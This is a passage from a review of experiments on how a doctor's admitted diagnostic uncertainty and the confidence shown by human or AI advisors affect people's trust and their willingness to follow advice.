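Cox and colleagues showed 111 members of the UK public two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor acknowledged uncertainty about the diagnosis in only one video. About 64% of participants preferred that version (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%), although it raised participants' worry by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

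Admitting uncertainty didn't reliably change trust, perceived competence or satisfaction, though the average rating for each rose slightly. A large loss is unlikely, because the 99% confidence intervals included falls of at most 0.30 points for trust, 0.06 for competence and 0.35 for satisfaction.

However, the video with more uncertainty also contained more information, such as which serious illnesses the doctor had considered. The most common reason for preferring it was a wish to be better informed, so some viewers may have valued the explanation and only tolerated the uncertainty. The averages also don't show that some viewers thought the doctor seemed more honest, while others saw a lack of confidence.

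The table summarizes how uncertainty affected each outcome. A dash means that the study didn't report the outcome separately.

| Comparison | Trust | Perceived competence | Satisfaction | Intention to follow advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not sure" or possible diagnoses (Bhise and colleagues) | Lower for "not sure" | Lower for "not sure" | Reports differ | Lower for "not sure" |
| Unsure or sure words (Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues) | No reliable change | – | – | – |
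| Unsure or sure manner (Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues) | Lower | – | – | – |
| Diagnostic uncertainty stated or not (Cox and colleagues) | No reliable change | No reliable change | No reliable change | – |
| Treatment uncertainty stated or not (Johnson and colleagues) | – | – | Lower, except with the computer | – |

### Asking patients about their own doctors

Ogden and colleagues (2002) surveyed 550 patients and 66 general practitioners at six practices in the south-east of England. The survey described eight things an unsure doctor might do and six the doctor might say, according to the review *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care*. Patients rated how each would affect their confidence, from 1 (not at all confident) to 5 (totally confident).

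Patients thought that statements such as "Let's see what happens" would damage their confidence in a doctor, and they expected more damage than the doctors did. They considered it harmless or even helpful for a doctor to consult a book or computer, but harmful to ask a nurse for advice. The finding about books conflicts with the result of the textbook video, perhaps because patients approve of a doctor looking things up in principle but react differently when they watch it happen. According to the review, the patients were speculating about effects that nobody had measured.

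Older patients and those who had known their doctor longer expected less damage. They may have had enough experience of the doctor's advice that a single "I don't know" would barely change their view of the doctor's general ability.

Patients who have struggled to get a diagnosis may see admitted uncertainty differently. Bontempo (2023), in *Patient attitudes toward clinicians' communication of diagnostic uncertainty*, notes that clinicians who are uncomfortable with uncertainty can seem to dismiss a patient's symptoms. According to Cox and colleagues, patients with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the womb lining grows outside the womb, wanted clinicians to be clear about diagnostic uncertainty. They often saw hearing about it as unpleasant but better than the alternative.

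A physician's comfort with uncertainty may also affect patient ratings. In *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty*, 85.8% of patients gave a top overall rating to physicians who tolerated uncertainty well, compared with about 82% for other physicians. But after adjustment, ratings of the least tolerant physicians did not differ reliably from those of the most tolerant. The study also measured how physicians felt about uncertainty, not whether they told patients about it.

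### Recorded consultations

Studies of real visits find less evidence of harm. Gordon and colleagues (2000), in *Physician expressions of uncertainty during patient encounters*, analyzed audiotapes of 43 physicians seeing 216 of their regular patients. The physicians voiced uncertainty in 71% of the visits, with phrases such as "it's not clear" and "my guess is". Patients were more satisfied when physicians expressed more uncertainty. But those physicians also gave more information, spoke more positively and involved patients more. Once the researchers controlled for such behavior, uncertainty no longer predicted satisfaction.

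Two other studies in the review by Dahm and colleagues found no association. Epstein and colleagues (2007) sent actors posing as patients to 100 physicians, secretly recorded the visits, and surveyed 4,746 of the physicians' real patients. Physicians who told the actors "I don't know" didn't get lower trust or satisfaction ratings from their real patients. Those patients hadn't heard the statements, though, so the study compares physicians' general habits and can't show how a patient reacts to a particular admission. In the Netherlands, Stortenbeker and colleagues (2019) filmed 18 general practitioners with 82 patients and found no relationship between the practitioners' use of words like "maybe" and patients' anxiety.

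In an experiment reported in *When physician-expressed uncertainty leads to patient dissatisfaction*, Cousin and colleagues (2013) asked 120 healthy people to imagine being the patient of a male or female physician who expressed high or low uncertainty, using phrases such as "I cannot tell you" and "probably". They also ran a field study, in which an independent rater scored the uncertainty that 36 physicians expressed in filmed visits with 69 patients. Uncertainty was associated with lower satisfaction only when the physician was a woman, and in the field study only when her patient was a man.

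This could mean that patients hold women to a harsher standard, as the researchers had predicted. But the 69 patients were split among four combinations of physician and patient gender, with an average of only about 17 in each. The oncologist's gender also made no difference in the Dutch cancer experiment.

### Why real visits can disagree with vignettes

The physicians Gordon and colleagues recorded expressed more uncertainty to patients who had more education, wanted more information and asked more questions. If such patients tend to be more satisfied anyway, admitting uncertainty can look helpful even when it does harm.

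Suppose a clinic has 100 patients who ask many questions and 100 who ask few. Admitting uncertainty lowers satisfaction by 5 percentage points in both groups, but physicians admit it mostly to patients who ask many questions.

| Patients | Satisfied if not told | Satisfied if told | Number told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who ask many questions | 90% | 85% | 80 |
| 100 who ask few questions | 70% | 65% | 20 |

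Of the 100 patients whose physicians admitted uncertainty, 81 are satisfied (68 who ask many questions and 13 who ask few). Of the 100 whose physicians didn't, 74 are satisfied (18 who ask many and 56 who ask few). A researcher who recorded these visits but ignored how many questions the patients ask would conclude that admitting uncertainty raised satisfaction by 7 percentage points.

A vignette study avoids this problem by randomly assigning who hears the uncertainty, but it also removes much of what makes a real admission tolerable. Someone reading a vignette can't ask what "not sure" means or hear what the physician will do about it, as a patient in a consultation can. Gordon and colleagues found that uncertainty came with more explanation and involvement. This may be a statistical problem to correct, but it may also reflect how physicians soften the effect of uncertainty. If so, comparing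 patients who received the same amount of explanation would hide part of what happens in a normal visit.

The patients in that study also already knew their physicians. Viewers of a video can judge the physician only by the scene they watch, much like laboratory participants who know nothing about an advisor's record. Results from the vignettes may therefore apply better to a first visit or an emergency department than to a tenth appointment with the same doctor.

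### Not knowing, listing, estimating and planning

Physicians who express uncertainty by saying "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" fare worst in surveys and written vignettes, though not in recorded visits. The same pattern appeared with sports predictions, where people rated an advisor lower for sounding unsure but accepted advice that described the outcome as uncertain.

A physician who lists possible diagnoses admits just as much uncertainty, but also shows that they know what could cause the symptoms. Some of Cox and colleagues' participants were relieved to hear that the doctor had considered cancer, while others became more worried when the doctor called it unlikely without ruling it out.

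None of the experiments described here gave patients a numeric probability. The closest example phrases that Dahm and colleagues collected were "there's a good chance that" and "that's not a hundred percent". Findings about percentages in sports predictions may not carry over to medical diagnoses, because a patient also needs to know what the remaining probability covers. A 90% chance of migraine is reassuring if the other 10% is a tension headache, but not if it is bleeding in the brain.

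There is limited evidence that offering a plan helps when a physician admits uncertainty. Dahm and colleagues report that offering a plan was associated with more trust, but they relied on interviews with 18 pediatric clinicians about how families react. The antibiotic videos come closest to testing a plan, because the physician admitted uncertainty and then looked up the answer, but the results differed depending on whether the physician used a book or a computer. "Let's see what happens" is also a plan of sorts, but it doesn't tell the patient what to watch for or when to come back.

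### When a confident diagnosis proves wrong

In laboratory studies, people lose more trust in a confident advisor than in a cautious one when the advice turns out to be wrong. Patients should therefore lose more trust in a physician after a confident misdiagnosis than after a tentative one, but none of these clinical studies compares patients' trust before and after a diagnosis proved wrong. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, some doctors expected admitting uncertainty to strengthen patients' trust, and others expected it to weaken that trust.

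Patients may also discover fewer errors than laboratory participants do. Dahm and colleagues note that most symptoms in primary care resolve within three months. Suppose a physician confidently gives 20 patients the wrong explanation for their symptoms, and 15 of them recover anyway. Those 15 have no reason to doubt the diagnosis and may even credit the physician with curing them. The other five are most likely to discover the error, but they may be seriously ill by then.

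A confident error can do harm before anyone discovers it. *Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty* warns that false reassurance could delay a correct diagnosis, because patients may see no need to consider other explanations. Similarly, people with a confident advisor bought less feedback in the weight-guessing experiment. Cox and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty made no reliable difference to how likely participants said they would be to seek help if their symptoms persisted or got worse. But most participants already said they would be very likely to return, which left little room for an increase, and answering a survey question doesn't take the time or money that a second visit would.

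*Something Else Going On?*, a study of children with chronic pain and their parents, cites interviews in which doubts about the diagnosis were closely tied to mistrust of the medical system. Families also said that they trusted a clinician less, and were less committed to the treatment, when the clinician didn't seem to understand the child's condition. These doubts were the families' own, and a confident diagnosis that they didn't believe could have caused them as easily as a clinician's admission of uncertainty.

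## Experiments comparing human and machine advisors

People may respond differently to an AI system than to a human advisor because it is more accurate, answers faster or phrases its advice differently. To test whether people also respond to the mere fact that an advisor is a machine, researchers give participants equally good answers from both sources and vary only whether the source is described as "another person" or "a computer algorithm". Any reliable difference in how participants respond must then come from their beliefs about the source.

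In laboratory experiments, people often give more weight to advice from a machine than to advice from a person. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The preference was weaker among people with expertise and when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues also found that judges favored algorithmic advice.

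One possible reason is that machines seem surer of their answers, even when they give no indication of how sure they are.

### What people assume about a silent machine

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested this in seven preregistered experiments, meaning that they recorded their plans in advance. The 113 participants in the first experiment looked at pairs of noisy images and picked the one in each pair with a faint striped pattern. They then watched two agents, a person and a robot, do the same task. On each trial, they saw which image the agent picked and how long it took, and guessed how confident the agent had been, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very).

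Neither agent displayed its confidence. The researchers generated both agents' answers and response times from the records of the same earlier human participant, so the robot was no faster or more accurate than the person on average. Yet participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. Calling the agent a robot thus raised the average rating by 8 points, almost as much as the 10-point difference between right answers (55) and wrong ones (45).

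Participants rated agents as more confident when the agents answered quickly, and when they got an easy question right rather than a hard one. People's own confidence tends to follow the same pattern, which suggests that participants weren't rating carelessly.

The table shows the average ratings in the five experiments that compared the perceived confidence of people and machines.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Machine described as | Machine's rating | Person's rating |
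|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | Find the pattern | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| 2 | 109 | Find the pattern | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 56 | Find the pattern | Computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| 4 | 59 | Compare countries' populations | Computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| 6 | 60 | Name the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

In the second experiment, both agents behaved like a machine. Their accuracy came from a neural network, and they answered in about a quarter of a second with little variation. The third experiment kept this behavior but removed the pictures of a person and a robot used in the first two, so the agents differed only in their label. The gap was still about 9 points.

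The gap was only 4 points in the fourth experiment, where the agents chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. This task is the most similar of the three in the table to asking a chatbot a factual question, so people may overestimate a chatbot's confidence less than the pattern-finding experiments suggest.

The ratings show which agent seemed surer, but not how often participants expected either one to be right. A rating of 46 can't mean a 46% chance of being right, because someone who guesses between two images is right half the time.

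Every participant also rated both a person and a machine, which could have led them to compare the two. In the first experiment, the gap between the person and the machine was largest early on, especially among participants who had watched the person first. It shrank as participants saw more of the agents' answers but didn't disappear.

Colombatto and Fleming preregistered the first five experiments between December 2022 and April 2023. People's beliefs about machines may have changed since then, as AI systems have become more capable and familiar.

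### Where the assumption comes from

In the sixth experiment, the person and the algorithm decided which of six emotions a face showed, and participants thought the two were about equally confident. People may not expect machines to be good at recognizing emotions, so Colombatto and Fleming suspected that the gap in perceived confidence in the other tasks came from beliefs about accuracy.

However, the ratings depended on which agent participants watched first. Those who watched the algorithm first rated the person higher (73.2 against 68.9), and those who watched the person first rated the algorithm higher (71.0 against 67.4). Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing people make odd choices made the algorithm look better. But participants rated the second agent higher in both orders, and ratings generally rose as they saw more faces, so an upward drift in ratings may explain the difference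 instead.

The seventh experiment directly tested the role of beliefs about accuracy. Its 57 participants first watched two algorithms do the pattern task and learned after each answer whether it was right. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Participants then watched both again without feedback and rated the algorithms' confidence. Both were now right 65% of the time, but participants rated the previously better one at 58.9 and the other at 55.1. Because the researchers had created the difference in expected accuracy, the experiment shows that such expectations can affect how confident a machine seems.

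Beliefs about accuracy may not be the whole explanation, though. A 25-point difference in past accuracy produced a gap of less than 4 points in perceived confidence. If the relationship is roughly linear, participants would have had to expect the algorithm to be nearly 60 points more accurate than the person to produce the 9-point gap in the third experiment, which isn't plausible when guessing alone gives 50%. This estimate is rough, because participants may not have noticed the full 25-point difference, and the second phase partly contradicted what they had learned in the first. But Colombatto and Fleming also think a general tendency to see AI as more confident adds to the effect of these beliefs. They mention that people may assume machines use logic and humans rely on intuition.

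The descriptions of the advisors may also have contributed. In the country quiz, participants were told that the person was "another participant who previously completed this task", while the algorithm "was built and trained to complete this task". They would have had reason to expect more from a trained advisor even if both had been human.

### When the judge has to decide

Colombatto and Fleming's fifth experiment measured advice taking. The 52 participants picked an image, saw the choice of either another participant or a computer algorithm, and could then change their answer. The advisor disagreed with them on 36% of trials, and participants changed their answer on about 30% of those.

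When an advisor disagreed with a participant, the odds that the participant would switch were about four times as high if the advisor was the algorithm. For example, someone who switched 15% of the time for a person would switch about 41% of the time for the algorithm. The two advisors were equally accurate, and about as accurate as the participants, so their answers gave participants no reason to favor the algorithm.

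This fits the idea that people defer to machines because machines seem confident, but participants in this experiment never rated the advisors' confidence. Someone who believes that algorithms are more accurate would follow them more often even without considering their confidence.

*What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change of mind* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024) also measured participants' confidence in their own answers. Fourteen people judged which of two clouds of moving dots was drifting closer to the vertical, and said whether they were sure. They then saw the answer of a human or machine partner, but not the partner's confidence, and could keep or change their own answer. Both partners were fictitious and equally accurate, and the researchers had told participants that the machine could make mistakes.

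| | Machine partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Participant was sure of the first answer | 59% | 63% |
| Participant switched after a disagreement | 54% | 35% |
| Final answer was right | 87% | 82% |

Participants were less confident in sessions with a machine partner, although their first answers were no less accurate. They rated their confidence before seeing the partner's answer, so the drop wasn't a reaction to being contradicted on that trial. In Dolan's *Believing you’re working with a machine lowers your confidence* (2025), Sanchez speculates that participants assumed the machine was better at the task and lowered their own confidence to make more use of its answers.

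The drop in confidence explains little of the extra switching. Participants switched about 49 percentage points more often when they were unsure, so a 4-point fall in the share of sure answers would add only about 2 points of switching. The actual difference was 19 points, so most of it must have come from something else, such as a belief that the machine was more accurate.

The extra switching improved participants' results because the partners were right 90% of the time on average, compared with 76% for participants' first answers. Participants would have done better with either partner if they had always copied the partner's answer. They therefore relied too little on the machine, and even less on the person.

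The experiment had only 14 participants, so it can't show how common this pattern is. Receiving advice may also affect confidence differently from expecting it. *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* reports that advice from an AI system can make people more overconfident.

In *Algorithm Credulity*, Chevrier, Corgnet and colleagues (2024) gave people deficient advice on a prediction task. Participants were more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a person, and this credulity reduced their expected earnings by 13%.

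Chevrier and colleagues propose that unpredictable, poor advice seems more credible from an algorithm than from a person. If a friend at a roulette table recommends red, then black, then black again, a gambler will probably conclude that the friend is guessing. The same recommendations from an algorithm may look like the result of a calculation too complicated to follow. According to *Mathieu Chevrier*, Université Côte d'Azur's profile of the first author, the more complex people think an algorithm is, the less vigilant they become and the more willing they are to follow its bad advice.

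### When people prefer a human source

People avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, according to a 2015 paper on "algorithm aversion" by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which Colombatto and Fleming cite. In Colombatto and Fleming's own advice experiment, participants could rarely tell which of the algorithm's answers were wrong, because they received feedback only on their own overall accuracy, every 11 trials. People who see each mistake might favor the algorithm less strongly than these participants did.

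The type of person named on the label also matters. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes an experiment with financial advice in the style of an AI system, an expert or an online community. Some participants saw correct labels, some saw none, and others saw wrong ones, such as an expert label on AI-style advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), which also varied the label separately from the advice, participants rated the same AI advice about half a standard deviation higher with an expert label than with no label, both for overall quality and for how well it suited the situation. The label made little difference to ratings of the expert advice.

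This is compatible with the experiments in which people favored an algorithm. The human advisor in those experiments was often just another participant, while the label "expert" signals that the advisor is qualified. The financial comparison was also between an expert label and no label, and it measured what people thought of the advice, not whether they followed it.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes two possible reasons why people are averse to algorithms, that they believe algorithms are less able and that they dislike choosing them. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) attributes differences in how people respond to human and AI advice largely to their prior beliefs. In all four of its datasets, both human and AI advice made people more accurate.

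Beliefs about an advisor's motives may matter as well as beliefs about its ability. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don’t*, describe how people distrust both human experts who stick to their advice, because consistency can be a sign of bias, and those who revise it, because revision suggests limited knowledge. People may be less inclined to suspect an algorithm of having an agenda. If so, it could be more persuasive than a person even if people thought the two were equally accurate and equally confident.

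### When both sources state their confidence

In *When Does Advisor Confidence Improve Decisions?* (2026), Chevrier and Massoni compared human and algorithmic advisors whose advice came with a statement of confidence. They distinguished discrimination from calibration, which they defined as how closely average confidence matches average accuracy.

Discrimination was the main influence on both whether participants adopted the advice and how accurate they were afterward, while calibration had a more limited effect. Anthropo-Lab's seminar summary of the research, *Impact of confidence in algorithmic and human advice perception*, reports that both properties affected how far people followed advice but doesn't specify which mattered more.

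The larger role of discrimination makes sense for the same reason Ben was more useful than Anna in the earlier example. It also fits the seven-advisor experiment by Zonca and colleagues, in which all the advisors were artificial and participants gained from the one with high discrimination.

The source of the advice mattered only when discrimination was high and the advisor was overconfident. Participants were then more likely to follow an algorithm than an equally overconfident person. They may have assumed that people exaggerate but that an algorithm's figures come from a calculation.

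This could lead to mistakes. Suppose a judge answering alone is right 65% of the time and knows it. On half the questions, an advisor says "95% sure" and is right 85% of the time. On the other half, the advisor says "75% sure" and is right 55% of the time. The judge follows the advisor whenever the advisor seems more likely to be right.

| Advisor says | Advisor is right | Judge takes the figure at face value | Judge subtracts 15 points for exaggeration |
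|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | Follows | Follows |
| 75% | 55% | Follows | Keeps own answer |
| **Judge's final accuracy** | | **70%** | **75%** |

A judge who subtracts 15 points from a person's stated confidence but not from an algorithm's will get fewer answers right with the algorithm, even though the two advisors are identical. But if the judge alone were right only 50% of the time, taking the stated confidence at face value would do no harm, because the advisor would be more accurate than the judge at both levels of confidence.

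The commitment account described earlier predicts that a machine's confidence will carry less weight than a person's if the machine has nothing to lose. But Chevrier and Massoni found that it usually made no difference whether the advice came from a person or an algorithm, and in the one exception the algorithm had more influence. People might still think that a company's reputation depends on its algorithm, but that isn't obviously a stronger commitment than a person's own.

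Participants who were better at telling their own right answers from their wrong ones were more conservative about taking advice. Those whose confidence was well calibrated relied more on the advisor's stated confidence, which helped them when the advisor had high discrimination but hurt them when the advisor was miscalibrated. Perhaps people who are right 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure expect the same of others, which would be a form of the presumption of calibration.

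### Separating confidence from beliefs about the source

An experiment has to vary both stated confidence and source to separate their effects. The table shows two hypothetical ways people might favor a machine, with the share of judges who follow the advice in each case.

| Advisor | Says "60% sure" | Says "90% sure" | Effect of higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
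| Machine, first pattern | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Machine, second pattern | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

In the first pattern, people trust the machine more than a person whatever it says, and its confidence has the same effect as a person's. In the second, they have no general preference for the machine but give its high confidence more weight than a person's.

Colombatto and Fleming's first six experiments and the one by Sanchez and colleagues varied only the source of the advice, so the machine's extra influence reflects what people believed about it, not any stated confidence. The same is true of algorithm credulity, because participants responded differently to the same advice. These beliefs can include an assumption that the machine is confident, but only Colombatto and Fleming's seventh experiment deliberately changed the beliefs behind that assumption, and it didn't measure whether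 participants followed the advice.

The benefit of high discrimination, however, comes from the stated confidence itself, since Chevrier and Massoni found that confidence mattered more than the source. The one difference they found between human and algorithmic advisors resembles the second pattern, because it concerned how far people trusted overconfident statements.

The two kinds of effect may also interact when a machine displays its confidence. People who see no confidence figure already assume that the machine is fairly sure. A displayed figure could replace that assumption, so a low one might make people follow the machine less than if it displayed none.

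## Experiments that display an AI system's confidence as a number

If people treat the confidence percentage an AI system displays as they treat a human advisor's confidence, we should expect them to follow the system more when the percentage is higher, even when its answer is wrong. We should also expect unjustified confidence to persuade them less once they have seen the system's mistakes. Finally, we should expect them to respond too much to how confident the system usually is, and too little to how its confidence changes from one answer to the next.

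### Whether a higher figure makes people follow

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, ran an early test with 72 online workers. Participants read profiles from the 1994 US census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They could then keep their prediction or use an AI model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. Participants completed 20 practice profiles and then 40 in the main test, and they learned the right answer after each one.

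Participants who saw the model's confidence figure chose the model more often when the figure was above 80%, while those who saw no figure chose it about equally often at all confidence levels. Question difficulty can't explain this difference, because the profiles covered the same range of confidence in both groups. The pattern held even for participants who had to choose before seeing the model's prediction.

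Yet showing the model's confidence didn't make the final predictions more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The model was more accurate at every level of confidence, so ignoring its low-confidence predictions couldn't help. Participants usually agreed with its high-confidence predictions already.

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied the confidence an AI displayed while keeping its accuracy constant. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and decided again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its confidence for individual photos varied by up to 15 points around that average. Participants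 never learned the right answers.

Participants adopted the AI's advice 40% of the time when its average confidence was 60%, 57% when it was 70%, and 70% when it was 80%. A 20-point rise in displayed confidence raised adoption by about 29 points, with no change in accuracy. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized this. Most thought its confidence was about right, as the presumption of calibration would suggest.

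The effect is much smaller when people only rate an answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some versions displayed 85% or 30% confidence, and others expressed high or low confidence in words. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62.

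Participants could judge the answer by its text and didn't have to act on it. Each saw only one confidence figure, so they couldn't compare a 30% answer with an 85% answer from the same chatbot. They may also have interpreted the figure differently. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, which would be a reason not to check it again.

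People can also give an AI's confidence little weight when they have better information. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people and AI systems answering questions together and found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The photo experiment offered no such explanations, so the percentage may have had more influence.

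### When the confident answer is wrong

The most detailed evidence on wrong answers comes from an experiment that expressed confidence in words. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering a puzzle, participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and an Italian phrase saying that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their answer. The AI was right on 50% of the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time. Participants received no feedback about which answers were right.

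On eight puzzles, the AI was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On seven, it was either highly confident and wrong or slightly confident and right. On the remaining five, it was moderately confident. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, but by only 2 points when it didn't.

The table shows how participants responded at each level of confidence. The first index compares how often they gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The second compares how often they stayed wrong after right advice with how often they corrected themselves. For both, 1 means the harmful and helpful responses were equally common, and higher values are worse.

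| AI's confidence | Misled by wrong advice | Failed to use right advice | Rated usefulness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Moderate | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Wrong advice misled participants more when the AI was highly confident. Even then, the index was below 1, so participants who started with the right answer kept it more often than they abandoned it. Low confidence had a larger effect on right advice, which participants then usually failed to use. This was a serious mistake, because someone who copied all the AI's answers would have got half the puzzles right.

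Fregosi and colleagues also report that miscalibrated confidence led people to follow wrong advice and reject right advice. They counted wrong advice as miscalibrated when the AI was highly confident and right advice as miscalibrated when it was only slightly confident, so this finding restates the effects of high and low confidence. It doesn't show that participants sensed a mismatch between the AI's confidence and its accuracy. All participants also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice, so some of the differences in the table may come from the puzzles. This could be why moderate confidence misled people less than low confidence did.

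Experiments with percentages found effects in the same direction. In the photo experiment, Li and colleagues' measure of misuse, which reflects following the AI when it was wrong, was 41% for the overconfident AI and 28% for the calibrated one. In the colored-dot experiment by Li and Steyvers described earlier, participants had only an AI's confidence to help them judge whether it was right. During the first 10 trials, they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers and 48% of the wrong answers from the AI with standard confidence.

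However, making an AI seem more confident than it should be can sometimes improve people's decisions, according to a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that Fregosi and colleagues cite. This could happen if people discount advice too heavily. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a judge is right 70% of the time, and the judge subtracts 15 points from any figure the AI displays. If the AI displays 80%, the judge treats it as 65% and keeps their own answer, which is right less often than the AI's. If it displays 90%, the judge treats it as 75% and follows the AI's more accurate advice. But displaying 90% would do harm if the AI were right only 60% of the time, because the judge would still follow it.

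### After people see the AI's mistakes

Li and colleagues repeated the photo experiment with 126 new participants. Before the main task, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave them the right answer to each of 10 practice photos and the AI's overall accuracy on those photos.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, no help | Accuracy gain, with help |
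|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

With help, participants no longer followed the overconfident AI more often than the calibrated one, but they overcorrected. If they had subtracted 10 points from each of its confidence figures, they would have followed the two about equally often. Instead, they went from following the overconfident AI 13 points more often than the calibrated one to following it 13 points less often. They also failed to make up for the underconfident AI's low figures. Participants who received help trusted the predictions of both miscalibrated AIs less than those of the calibrated one, although all three were equally accurate.

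The statement may have caused most of this effect. Ten photos are barely enough to tell an AI that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time, and participants may have taken the word "overconfident" as a general criticism of the AI. Every participant in the second experiment got both the statement and the feedback, so their effects can't be separated.

Feedback alone can also make people too cautious. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports about 18,000 responses from a betting game with 60 rounds per person. In each round, participants saw an AI's answer to an invented question and its confidence as a percentage, bet up to 10 cents on whether the answer was right, and then learned the result.

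For one group, the AI gave five wrong answers in a row after the tenth round, with confidence between 70% and 100%. These participants bet about 5 cents on average and judged correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors. Their bets stayed lower over the remaining 45 rounds, even though the AI's confidence was again a good guide to its accuracy. Five right answers given with 10% to 40% confidence did less damage, just as people had been more lenient with underconfident human advisors. In a version with one confident error, bets fell by only half a cent, which was not a reliable difference.

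Participants could bet that the AI was right or that it was wrong, so the size of a bet shows how sure they were that they could tell which, not necessarily how willing they were to follow the AI. After the confident errors, they seem to have become less sure of what its percentages meant.

Li and Steyvers' participants recovered better. Over 50 trials, they went from accepting 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers to accepting 19%, while their acceptance of its right answers rose to 92%. They got steady feedback and the AI was overconfident throughout, so the same correction worked every time. They also had no answer of their own to fall back on, so they had less reason to dismiss the AI altogether.

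People need feedback on the right answers to learn which AI advisors are reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with language models that displayed no confidence figure. When participants learned the right answers, a model that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48%.

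### Average confidence and differences between answers

The prediction that people overvalue an advisor's average confidence comes from the seven-advisor experiments by Zonca and colleagues. Their participants knew the advisors were artificial, so the result applies at least to simple machines that judge moving dots. None of the other experiments described here varied an AI's average confidence and its discrimination separately, but some tested one or the other.

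The photo experiments tested the effect of average confidence. Without help, participants responded strongly to it, but they could not have known it was uninformative. With help, the AIs whose confidence averaged 60% and 80% had almost the same influence. Zonca and colleagues' participants, by contrast, kept giving average confidence too much weight even after seeing each advisor's record. The explicit warning about the AI's calibration may explain the difference.

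*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) tested discrimination. Its 110 participants each completed 100 trials. In each trial, they watched a three-second animation of dots in four colors and chose the most common color. They then saw an AI's choice and its confidence from 0 to 100, and could revise their answer before learning the correct one. Each participant worked with one of five AIs.

The table gives each AI's discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no discrimination. The last column applies the researchers' formula to an ideal judge who knows exactly how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. This judge has a 55% chance of being right on each question, which matches the participants' average accuracy.

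| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | Participants alone | Participants with AI | Ideal judge with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

The ideal judge follows the AI whenever its confidence implies a better than 55% chance of being right. With the AI in the fourth row, the judge follows it on about two thirds of the questions, and the AI is right on about 97% of those. The judge answers the rest alone and gets 55% of them right, for an overall accuracy of about 82%.

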